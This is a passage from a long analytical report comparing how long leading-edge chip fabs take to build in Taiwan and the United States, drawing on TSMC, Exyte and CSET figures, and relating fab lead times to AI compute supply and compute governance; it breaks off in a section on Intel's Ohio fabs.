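# Chip-factory construction times in Taiwan and the United States: what they mean for AI timelines and for control of chip supply

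## How a leading-edge fab is built and how its output becomes AI compute

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, discs that each carry many chips. Most companies that design AI chips don't own a fab. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips under contract. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the largest foundry. The industry groups its manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres although the names don't match any measured size. In 2026 the leading edge, meaning the most advanced nodes in volume production, consists of 3 nm and 2 nm, which TSMC calls N3 and N2.

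Nearly all leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan. A new one takes about a year and a half to build there and three years or more in the United States, though both figures depend on what the builder counts. Construction time limits how fast the world can add computing power for AI, so it affects AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI systems will reach stated levels of capability. It also means that no country can replace a lost fab quickly, so the location of fabs largely determines which governments can direct, slow or stop the supply of chips.

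### From an empty site to full output

Work starts with a site, a design and permits. A fab uses a lot of power and water, so the builder needs utility connections as well as regulatory approvals. Permitting and infrastructure are the biggest risks of delay for mid-size fabs, according to SMMA's *Speed and Resiliency Still Rule*, an interview from a firm that designs them. Some major equipment takes more than a year to arrive, so owners make decisions before they have complete information. This stage has no standard length. Mint reports that TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and broke ground the next year.

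In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, said that a new fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion. By his figures, construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete. The core of the building is the cleanroom, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. It covers about 40,000 square metres in Blaschitz's example. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a fab replaces all of its air every three seconds.

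Builders finish the shell with its wiring and pipes, then install the air handling, then check that temperature, pressure and humidity hold steady, according to a 3DTested report on TSMC's second Arizona fab. They also test every point where a machine will draw gas, water, chemicals or power. In Blaschitz's example, 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each make 100,000 connections to test. Once the cleanroom is clean enough and the connections pass, the fab is what the construction firm JE Dunn calls "ready for equipment".

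Crews then install the manufacturing machines, a stage called tool move-in. One machine can cost from $10 million to $400 million, according to ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*. The most expensive are EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, and reassembles and tests it on site. Patel says this takes many months.

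Qualification is the testing that shows a new line makes working chips to specification. It is slow at the leading edge because a wafer passes through more than 1,000 steps, and engineers must transfer each step from an existing fab and validate it in the new one. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), citing the newspaper Nikkei, says that qualifying the lines and raising output takes up to a year after the tools are in, and longer for the most advanced chips. If a whole project takes two to three years, that leaves one to two years for the building and the cleanroom.

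After qualification, the fab enters volume production and ships chips commercially, but it is still far from full output. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Capital spending therefore comes well before the output it pays for. TrendForce reported that Wei expected TSMC's 2026 capital spending to contribute little to output that year and only marginally in 2027.

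Some of this work can overlap. Owners order machines while builders are still pouring concrete, and utilities can lay power lines at the same time. During the ramp, crews keep installing machines while the first lines run. *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, by Dan Hamling of the consultancy Deloitte, describes teams that buy, receive, install and qualify hundreds of tools at once. This overlap makes the schedule fragile, and McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed* warns that a single misstep or process change can delay a ramp. Other steps must happen in sequence however much a company spends. Crews cannot install machines until the room is clean, and they cannot qualify a line until it has all its machines.

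### When the clock starts

The gap in Blaschitz's comparison of countries depends on where each count starts and ends. He gave 38 months for an American fab, from permitting and design to the start of wafer production, and about 20 months for a very large fab in Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest gives no starting point for the Taiwanese figure, and its end point is also uncertain. The supplier Entegris, in a summary of a panel on which Blaschitz spoke, repeats his figure of about 20 months for an empty site, but in answer to a question about how long it takes to become ready for equipment. If that is what the figure measures, a Taiwanese fab would still need up to a year of tool work and qualification, which would bring the total to roughly 32 months and close most of the gap with the United States. If the 20 months instead end with a running fab, the gap is as wide as Blaschitz claimed.

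Wei didn't say when his two to three years begin either, and he had a reason to stress the difficulty, because an analyst had just asked him about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for his own fab. TSMC's own schedule in Taiwan looks faster. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on that month's earnings call. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, though site work may well have begun earlier.

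Individual projects with known dates are a better guide to construction times than averages, provided they are measured between the same milestones. TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in commercial production since the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). That was about four and a half years after the project was announced in 2020 and about three and a half years after ground-breaking in 2021. Both figures are correct, but critics of American construction will tend to quote the longer one and TSMC the shorter.

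A fab's lead time can be counted from the decision to build (in practice, the public announcement), from the permit application, or from ground-breaking. In this report, "lead time" means the time from ground-breaking to volume production unless another starting point is given.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It starts as a blank wafer in a logic fab. Machines deposit material, print a pattern with light, etch away what the pattern exposes, and repeat. Patel counts about 70 rounds of printing for a 3 nm wafer, 20 of them with EUV. A common industry rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per round, so the wafer would spend about two and a half to three and a half months in the fab. This is loosely consistent with the 80 days of inventory TSMC held in the first quarter of 2026, though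 that figure also covers raw materials, finished wafers and older nodes.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Advanced packaging then connects the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Both memory and packaging ran short at times between 2024 and 2026. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so a processor made in Arizona is flown to Taiwan to be packaged into an accelerator.

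After testing, manufacturers mount the packages in servers and ship the servers to a data centre. Chipmakers seldom publish times for these later steps, and the table gives only an order-of-magnitude figure for them.

| Step | Usual time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a new fab | 2–3 years | Wei of TSMC; Patel |
| Ramp it to full output | 1–2 years more | Wei of TSMC |
| Process one 3 nm wafer | about 2.5–3.5 months | rule of thumb, with Patel's count of rounds |
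| Package, test and mount in servers | weeks to a few months | rough estimate |
| Build a data centre | under 1 year; 8 months at Amazon's fastest | Patel |

Because lead times differ, spending expands some parts of the chain much faster than others. A cloud company that wants more capacity can have a data center building in a year. But if every existing fab is full, the chips to put in it depend on decisions a foundry made three or more years earlier.

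The industry measures AI chips in gigawatts, where one gigawatt is the number of accelerators that fills a data centre drawing that much power. For Nvidia's Rubin generation, Patel estimates that one gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. These are round numbers from an analyst who sells such data, but they allow a rough conversion of delay into compute. A one-year delay to a fab that makes 20,000 3 nm wafers a month means 240,000 fewer wafers, enough for the main processors in about 4.4 gigawatts if every wafer went to Rubin and the memory were available. For comparison, Patel put OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts each in March 2026.

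Supply can also grow for a while without a new building. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Tainan to 3 nm work and getting more wafers out of its existing machines. AI companies can also outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, which left many for AI companies to bid on. Fewer are left as accelerators move to 3 nm. According to a figure that Patel's interviewer quoted to him, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to take 70% or more of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2027. Patel thinks phone and PC makers have few wafers left to give up. If he is right, construction time mattered less for AI in 2024 than it will in 2027.

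### Why compute matters and why governments can reach it

Developers use compute to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better ones, and to serve customers. More compute has generally meant more capable systems, although the relation is not fixed. Patel points out that GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run on the same Nvidia H100 because of improvements in training and design. A chip shortage therefore slows AI progress without stopping it, and how much it does so depends on how far better methods can substitute for more hardware.

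Compute also interests people who work on AI policy because governments can control it more easily than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that compute has four features useful for governance. It is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a conspicuous amount of power. It is excludable because a seller or a government can withhold a physical chip, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their performance. Its supply chain is also concentrated in very few companies.

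The evidence here is strongest for the last of these. One company sells EUV machines, three make HBM, and three can make leading-edge logic chips, one of them on a far larger scale than the others. Quantifiability is weaker than it looks. Patel puts the performance gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations at about 20 times on some models when they serve text at a given speed, although both use the same process node and their rated arithmetic differs by much less. An inspector who counted chips, or even added up their specifications, could misjudge what a data centre can do by a large factor.

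### How much TSMC makes, and how much of it in Taiwan

TSMC is usually said to make more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. Mint repeated this figure in December 2026, naming Samsung and Intel as the only other producers. The US Department of Commerce used it in April 2024 for the most advanced logic chips, according to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026). The set of chips that counts as most advanced has changed since then, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate of about nine in ten.

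Market-share figures are firmer, but they combine revenue from old and new nodes. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 69.9% in 2025 and Samsung's at 7.2% (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). TSMC's share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). A rival firm, Counterpoint, put it at 75% in the third quarter. Counterpoint's much lower figure of 38% for 2025 uses a wider definition of the industry.

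The weakness of the alternatives supports the claim about the leading edge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, Samsung's 3 nm yield (the proportion of chips on a wafer that work) was 30% to 40% for much of 2025, too low to attract large outside orders.

Almost all of TSMC's leading-edge output comes from Taiwan. Mint reports that the company makes nearly all of its 2 nm chips there, and in April 2026 Wei named only two sites for N2, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TSMC now plans to start its first 3 nm volume production abroad in the third quarter of 2027, at its second Arizona fab, followed by a fab in Japan in 2028. If the 90% figure is roughly right, Taiwan therefore makes about nine in ten of the world's leading-edge chips at the end of 2026. Production of AI accelerators is slightly less concentrated in Taiwan, because Nvidia's Blackwell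 processors use an older node and the first Arizona fab already makes some of them, but those chips still go to Taiwan for packaging.

TSMC forecasts, without giving a firm date, that about 30% of its most advanced chips will come from the United States once it completes the five-fab Arizona project as planned in late 2025. Most of the new plants Wei outlined in October 2026 are still in Taiwan, with 13 for advanced chips and packaging planned there over the next few years and five or six abroad. Wei has also said that the newest node starts in Taiwan because TSMC wants its first fabs close to the research teams that developed it. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for those fabs.

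## Building in Taiwan: TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Tainan

Building a fab takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to a comparison of four regions that Blaschitz's company, Exyte, presented in early 2025. Tom's Hardware reported the comparison in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Region | Permits and design (months) | Construction starts in month | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
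|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Each total adds the construction time to the shortest time for permits and design. Using the longest time instead gives 26 months for Taiwan and 44 for the United States, so the gap hardly changes. More than half of the gap comes from construction. An American builder who got permits as quickly as a Taiwanese one would still need 30 months.

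The figures are based on the experience of one builder, Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years, but the table doesn't show how many projects each row is based on. Semiconductor Digest reports that Blaschitz used one Taiwanese fab as his example and wouldn't name its owner but said it was American, so the fab wasn't TSMC's. No American company makes leading-edge logic chips in Taiwan, so the fab was probably for memory or older chips. Blaschitz was also using the comparison to argue for "virtual commissioning", in which the builder tests a digital model of the fab before work starts on the real one.

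The dates of TSMC's own projects help to settle where the Taiwanese count ends.

### Why Taiwan builds faster

Permits are one of Exyte's main explanations. A fab that TSMC is building in Tainan, next to its 5 nm and 3 nm site, Fab 18, shows how quickly they can come. TSMC told the city at the end of November 2025 that it needed land, and the land was available the following March, according to *南科整地 迎台積2奈米廠* (聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*). The environmental review ran at the same time. *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* (Chang and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC's proposal went online for public comment on 12 February, the notice period ended on 4 March and the review committee planned to meet on 26 March. TSMC signed a lease in June, about seven months after it asked for land, which is close to Exyte's minimum of six months for permits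 and design. The Tainan city government says that work on the site has begun.

However, a count that starts with TSMC's request leaves out much of the city's work. By then, the city was already expropriating 375 hectares around the science park, and it had paid the owners and taken over the land it needed.

Crews in Taiwan also work around the clock, which Exyte says American and European crews don't. Their experience saves time too. Blaschitz said Taiwanese construction drawings contain half as much as Western ones, because people who build fabs every day don't need the rest. They get this practice from TSMC, which built an average of four new fabs a year from 2017 to 2024, according to *〈台積技術論壇〉擴產火力全開 全球18座晶圓廠同步建設* (魏, 2026), a report on the company's technology forum that May. TSMC also tends to build new fabs beside old ones, so contractors can repeat much of an earlier design and suppliers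 are already nearby. Exyte says construction costs about half as much in Taiwan as in the United States, although the machines cost about the same in both places.

### From ground-breaking to volume production

The table lists TSMC's recent Taiwanese projects with the best starting date available for each. Dates after October 2026 are plans.

| Fab | Starting point | Volume production | Time between |
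|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan, first phase (5 nm) | ground-breaking, January 2018 | first half of 2020 | a little over 2 years |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu, and Fab 22, Kaohsiung (2 nm) | start of construction, 2022 | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 3 years |
| Fab 25, Taichung (1.4 nm) | first piles, November 2025 | second half of 2028 | 32–37 months |
| New 3 nm fab, Tainan | described to investors, April 2026 | first half of 2027 | 9–14 months |
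| Further 3 nm fab, Tainan | announcement, October 2026 | first half of 2028 | 15–20 months |

Fab 18 is the clearest completed example and took a little over two years. TSMC later added 3 nm lines at the same site, and these reached volume production at the end of 2022.

The 2 nm fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung took about a year longer, nearly as long in total as TSMC's first Arizona fab took from ground-breaking. They were the first fabs for a new process and could not ship chips until that process was ready, so slow construction probably didn't cause the extra year. TSMC also changed its plan for the Kaohsiung site from older nodes to 2 nm in 2023, after work had started. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14 (TSMC's name for 1.4 nm), build the capacity and ramp it up.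 Faster construction would therefore bring forward little output from a node's first fabs.

Fab 25 in Taichung will be the first test of this for A14. Crews began driving piles there in early November 2025. 聯合新聞網's *台積電中科1.4奈米建廠 進度超預期* reports that trial production could start as early as the third quarter of 2027, but it gives no source for the schedule. That would be 20 to 22 months after the first piles, and volume production would follow about a year later.

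Exyte allows only 13 months for construction in Taiwan. Even the optimistic schedule for Taichung has at least 20 months between the first piles and trial wafers, and Fab 18 took over two years to reach volume production. The 13 months therefore most likely cover the building and its cleanroom, and the 19-month total most likely ends when the fab is ready for equipment. TSMC needs roughly two to three years in Taiwan to get from ground-breaking to volume production, the same range that Wei gives for building a fab. By this measure, Taiwan is still faster than the United States, but less than twice as fast.

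### The October 2026 fab as a test

Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan on 15 October 2026 because of strong customer demand. Nineteen months later is mid-May 2028, which is inside the planned window, so the plan seems at first to fit Exyte's figure if volume production is the end point.

The fit depends on nothing having happened at the site before October. If tool installation and qualification take a year, the upper end of TrendForce's reported range, the building must be ready by the end of June 2027. If construction takes 13 months, crews would have had to start by the end of May 2026, more than four months before the announcement. TSMC says it has cut the time needed to bring lines into volume production by more than 20%, partly by using AI to schedule work and check new machines. With that saving, construction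 could have started as late as August 2026, which is still before the announcement.

TSMC described its other new 3 nm fab in Tainan to investors in April 2026 and expects volume production there at most 14 months later. Every schedule in Exyte's table allows more time than that to build, equip and qualify a fab, so the building must have been well advanced by April. TSMC may also have started the October fab early, or it may plan to use space in a building it already has.

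On the day of the announcement, however, the Tainan government promised to help TSMC obtain water, power and public facilities for the new fab and to speed up its permits, so some of the approvals were evidently still missing. If construction began only after October 2026 and the fab still ships chips by June 2028, TSMC will have built a complete leading-edge fab in about 20 months. An earlier start, or a delay into 2029, would confirm that 19 months is the time for the building alone.

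### More wafers from existing buildings

TSMC can avoid construction time by changing what its existing fabs make. It used to stop adding capacity to a node once the node reached its planned size. In April 2026, Wei said the company had dropped this practice for 3 nm because of demand from AI.

The main method is to convert 5 nm machines to 3 nm work. This is possible because the two processes share many types of machine, and the cleanroom, pipes and power supply are already there. TSMC also shares spare capacity among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm fabs, and 魏 reports that it has linked them and uses AI to plan production across all three. Closing two old fabs, Fab 2 and Fab 5, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, frees a smaller amount of space that TSMC plans to use for leading-edge work.

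Revenue gives a rough idea of how much all this yields. The 3 nm node brought in 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, according to 张, while the company's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from 3 nm grew by roughly 70% in two quarters, before either of the new 3 nm fabs in Tainan had opened, while revenue from 5 nm stayed about flat. Part of the growth came from higher prices and extra machines in existing buildings, and these figures don't separate their effects from that of conversion. The number of wafers grew more slowly. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

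TSMC's longer-term figures combine converted lines with new fabs. It expects its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity to grow by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it. It expects 2 nm capacity to grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in October Wei said that it would more than double in 2027 alone. Growth that fast needs new buildings. Conversion is limited because every machine that moves to 3 nm stops making 5 nm wafers, which AI chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell still need.

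### Spending and the number of projects

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it to $60–64 billion in July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept that range in October. TSMC assigns 70% to 80% of the budget to advanced processes, about 10% to specialty chips, and the rest to packaging, testing and the masks that carry chip patterns.

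Actual spending was behind that pace. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts it at $40.64 billion for the first nine months. To reach its range, TSMC would have to spend $19–23 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. The gap may simply reflect machine deliveries that bunch at the end of the year. But while TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he saw no bottlenecks to expansion, in October he called the supply of equipment tight. He added that TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers.

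TSMC counts its projects in more than one way. At the May forum it said it was building or converting 18 fabs, 12 of them in Taiwan and five of the 18 for packaging. In October, according to 张's transcript, Wei said nearly 20 were under construction, although the summary above the transcript gives nearly 25. The lower number fits better with his list of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The pace has clearly risen, from an earlier average of four new fabs a year to nine a year in 2025 and 2026.

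Wei had reasons not to build even faster. In July he told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast but not the total, since several customers may be counting on winning the same business. An empty fab would be very expensive, so TSMC sends its own staff to check whether the data centres meant for its chips are being built and have power. This caution causes part of the delay between demand and supply, and that part would remain even if fabs could be built instantly.

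### Land, power, water and labour

Land is the most visible limit on TSMC's plans. The fab beside Fab 18 is the company's first on land owned by a local government. The Tainan park already holds 20 completed TSMC plants, and the new site covers only about 15 hectares. In Taichung, TSMC switched a site planned for a 2 nm fab to 1.4 nm. 聯合新聞網 reports talk among suppliers that an even newer node may also go there, because another site near Tainan won't be ready in time. Older lines that stay in Taiwan take up land that the newest node could use, which is one reason for TSMC to put additional 3 nm capacity in Arizona and Japan.

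Electricity supply is a limit for the whole island, and new fabs will add to demand. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and close to half of the island's electricity is generated from imported gas. During the disruption in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May, about six weeks ahead. The company expected no near-term effect on its fabs and said it held safety stocks of chemicals and gases such as helium.

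Water is scarce in Taiwan in some years. During the 2021 drought, the government cut irrigation to farmland so that factories could keep running, and TSMC bought water by the truckload. The company recycles much of the water it uses and aims to return more than it consumes by 2040, but a fab that opens in 2028 will still need water from the local network.

Labour may be the hardest limit to overcome at the current pace. Building a fab takes many more people than running one. TSMC expects to have 1,400 employees and about 500 contractors at the new Tainan site once it is finished. If Exyte's figure of 30 million hours of work applies to a fab built in 13 months, construction needs more than 11,000 workers on average, assuming each works 200 hours a month. Packaging plants need fewer, and TSMC's 13 Taiwanese projects will not all be at the same stage. Still, crews that were used to four new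 fabs a year now have to staff about twice as many, so the experienced workers who make Taiwan fast have to be divided among more sites.

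## Building in the United States: TSMC in Arizona, Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas

TSMC usually takes two to three years from ground-breaking to volume production in Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, and its second will take more than four and a half if it opens on schedule. American crews build more slowly, but much of the extra time in the United States came from companies slowing work on half-built fabs while they waited for customers or subsidies. Intel did this, and TSMC and Samsung probably did too.

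### The Arizona campus, fab by fab

By December 2026, TSMC had broken ground on five fabs at its campus on the northern edge of Phoenix. Dates after 2026 are plans.

| Fab | Announced | Ground-breaking | Tool move-in | First target | Current target | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 (4 nm) | 2020 | 2021 | from 2022 | 2024 | in production since fourth quarter of 2024 | about 3.5 years |
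| Fab 2 (3 nm) | December 2022 | by December 2022 | fourth quarter of 2026 | 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | at least 55–57 months |
| Fab 3 (2 nm and 1.6 nm) | April 2024 | late April 2025 | September 2027 | 2028–2030 | no exact date | 36–40 months (estimate) |
| Fab 4 (2 nm and 1.6 nm) | March 2025 | March 2026 | no date | no date | no date | unknown |
| Fab 5 (1.4 nm) | March 2025 | 4 December 2026 | no date | no date | no date | unknown |

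When TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, it said construction had already started, so 55 months is a minimum. The tool dates for the second and third fabs come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Crews were installing machines in the second fab by early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Focus Taiwan had reported in January that installation in the third fab would also begin in 2026, but that was probably a mix-up with the second fab, because TSMC had broken ground on the third only nine months earlier.

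The estimate for the third fab assumes that it takes seven to eleven months to go from tool installation to volume production, as TSMC plans for the second. It would then ship chips between April and August 2028, early in the 2028 to 2030 range that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gave for completion. At the same pace, the fourth fab would open in the first half of 2029 or soon after, and the fifth around the beginning of 2030.

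Even the ground-breaking dates are somewhat uncertain. Mint reports that the fourth fab broke ground in March 2026, but in July Chen described the work there as site preparation. Counting from the first foundations instead of the reported ground-breaking would give a shorter lead time for the same fab.

Most of the first fab's delay came after machines began to arrive. President Biden attended a ceremony for the first machine in 2022 (Hindustan Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*), less than two years after ground-breaking, and volume production took about two more years. TSMC now plans to complete this stage at the second fab in less than half the time, though the comparison is rough because a ceremony for one machine can come well before a building is ready for the rest. The building stage has not become faster. The third fab needs about 28 months from ground-breaking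 to tool move-in, slightly longer than the 24 months that Exyte allows for construction in the United States.

### Why the second fab slipped and then sped up

TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers when it postponed the first fab from 2024 to 2025, according to the technology site Wccftech. But the fab began commercial production in late 2024, still within the original target year. TSMC had planned for most of the three and a half years from the start.

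The second fab had a different problem. TSMC first aimed for 2026, but in January 2024 Mark Liu, then its chairman, told analysts to expect 2027 or 2028. He said crews were already building the shell, but TSMC had not decided which process to install, and the choice depended partly on how much support the US government would offer. He also said that TSMC chooses what to put into most of its overseas fabs based on customer demand.

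Liu had a reason to stress the importance of subsidies, because TSMC was negotiating for a subsidy under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that supports American chip production. The later dates suggest that customers mattered more. TSMC secured its award in November 2024, but Wei did not tell investors until January 2026 that the company had moved the second fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Hindustan Times now gives the third quarter of 2027. Wei said American customers had urged the company to hurry. TSMC therefore had little reason to finish the building quickly during some of those 55 months, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

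Labour could become a limit again as TSMC builds more of the campus at once. The White House estimates that the expansion supports more than 12,000 construction jobs, IBTimes UK reports. Exyte's figure for hours of work implies an average of about 6,000 workers for a fab that takes 24 months, so 12,000 would be enough for two. TSMC has three fabs at some stage of construction in Phoenix and also plans to build packaging plants. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) gives an earlier White House estimate of 40,000 construction jobs over four years, but that figure may count everyone who works there at any point.

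### What TSMC has pledged

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona started at $12 billion in 2020 and rose to $65 billion for three fabs. In March 2025 the company added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion for four more fabs, which brought the total to $265 billion and ten fabs.

Reports of the December 2026 ground-breaking give different figures for this total. Mint presented the latest $100 billion as new and put the total at more than $165 billion, but also gave $265 billion in the same article. President Trump said $365 billion several times that day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*, a TSMC spokesperson said the total had not increased from $265 billion, which already included the $100 billion from July.

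AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC has no timeline for spending the total, so the total is a poor guide to how soon chips will arrive. The ground-breaking dates give a better idea of the pace. TSMC broke ground on the fourth fab eleven months after the third, and on the fifth about nine months after the fourth. If it keeps breaking ground on a new fab every nine months, it will start the tenth in September 2030 and ship chips from it in late 2033 or early 2034.

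TSMC forecasts that Arizona will have about 30% of its most advanced capacity. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* repeats that figure, although TSMC first gave it when the plan was much smaller. Either nobody has updated the figure or TSMC expects to add advanced capacity in Taiwan about as fast as in Arizona, and in both cases most of the newest capacity stays in Taiwan.

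At the December ceremony, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American factories would go from making less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips the country uses to 40% and then 50%. These are shares of American demand, so they can be much higher than the share of TSMC's output without contradicting it. They are also a politician's forecast at a publicity event, and they depend on fabs that have no opening dates.

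### The case that permits are to blame

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that regulation is an underrated reason for slow construction in the United States. VerWey used an industry database, World Fab Forecast, to count the days from the start of construction to the start of production for each of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

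The average construction time for a fab worldwide was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas, where most of the fabs are in the United States, averaged 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower.

The American average also rose by 38%, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan built 27 fabs in each of those decades, and its average rose only from 610 days to 642. The gap therefore grew from less than two months to about nine. An American fab in the 2010s took 43% longer on average than a Taiwanese one, much less than the twofold difference in Exyte's comparison.

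These averages combine very different projects without adjusting for a fab's process or owner. Size also matters a good deal. Taiwan's four largest fabs, those that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 731 days on average, while the United States built none of that size. The American average for the 2010s also rests on only 22 fabs, so a few stalled projects could distort it. Two fabs that each stood idle for three years would add about 100 days, more than a third of the gap with Taiwan. This is plausible because Intel left Fab 42 in Arizona empty for several years that decade when demand was weak.

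A more basic problem with using the 38% rise as evidence about permits is that VerWey's count starts when construction does. He notes that it leaves out the permitting and preparation that come first, so a long wait for permission to build cannot have caused the rise. Permits that hold up a project after work has started could have contributed, but the database does not record them.

His case against permits has to rest on other evidence, which concerns two federal laws. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental review of any "major federal action". Between 2010 and 2018, the government completed 1,276 full environmental impact statements, which took 4.5 years on average. A private fab does not normally count as a federal action, but VerWey warned that a federal subsidy could turn it into one, in which case the CHIPS Act might have delayed the fabs it subsidized.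 The 4.5-year average covers federal projects of all kinds, though, so it is weak evidence of how long a fab's review would take.

The second law, the Clean Air Act, applies to fabs whether or not they receive public money. It requires one permit before construction and another for operation, and a 2017 White House report found that the process could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. It can also slow a working fab, because new machines may need new permits. Intel obtained a flexible permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, that approved changes in advance as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. The company made 150 to 200 changes under the permit and said this saved hundreds of business days. Intel wanted more such permits, so it had a reason to emphasize the savings, but the example still shows how regulation can slow the stage in which engineers install and adjust machines.

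VerWey also points to Singapore, where the government prepares industrial sites with power and roads before a company arrives. As in Tainan, this early work shortens the wait for permits.

### What has changed in the law since 2021

Congress has dealt with much of the NEPA problem. In 2023 it set deadlines of two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. In October 2024 it exempted many fabs with CHIPS Act funding from NEPA review, so the delay VerWey feared most no longer threatens most of those projects. Neither law removed the requirement for Clean Air Act permits.

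On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a much broader law, the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. It speeds up environmental approvals for energy projects and limits when and how opponents can challenge a project in court. Fabs would probably benefit most through their power supply, because they need large grid connections and delays to power plants or transmission lines can hold them up. The law came too late to affect any of the schedules in this section.

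### Intel in Ohio

Most of the delay at Intel's site in New Albany, Ohio, came after ground-breaking. Permit problems would have caused delays mainly before then, so the site is evidence that permits don't explain the gap with Taiwan.

Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later (ABC News, *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*), sooner than the 14 months or more that Exyte allows for permits and design in the United States. Intel could have started even earlier, because it seems to have delayed the ground-breaking to press Congress to pass the CHIPS Act (Engadget, *Intel once again delays its long-awaited Ohio chip fabrication facilities*).

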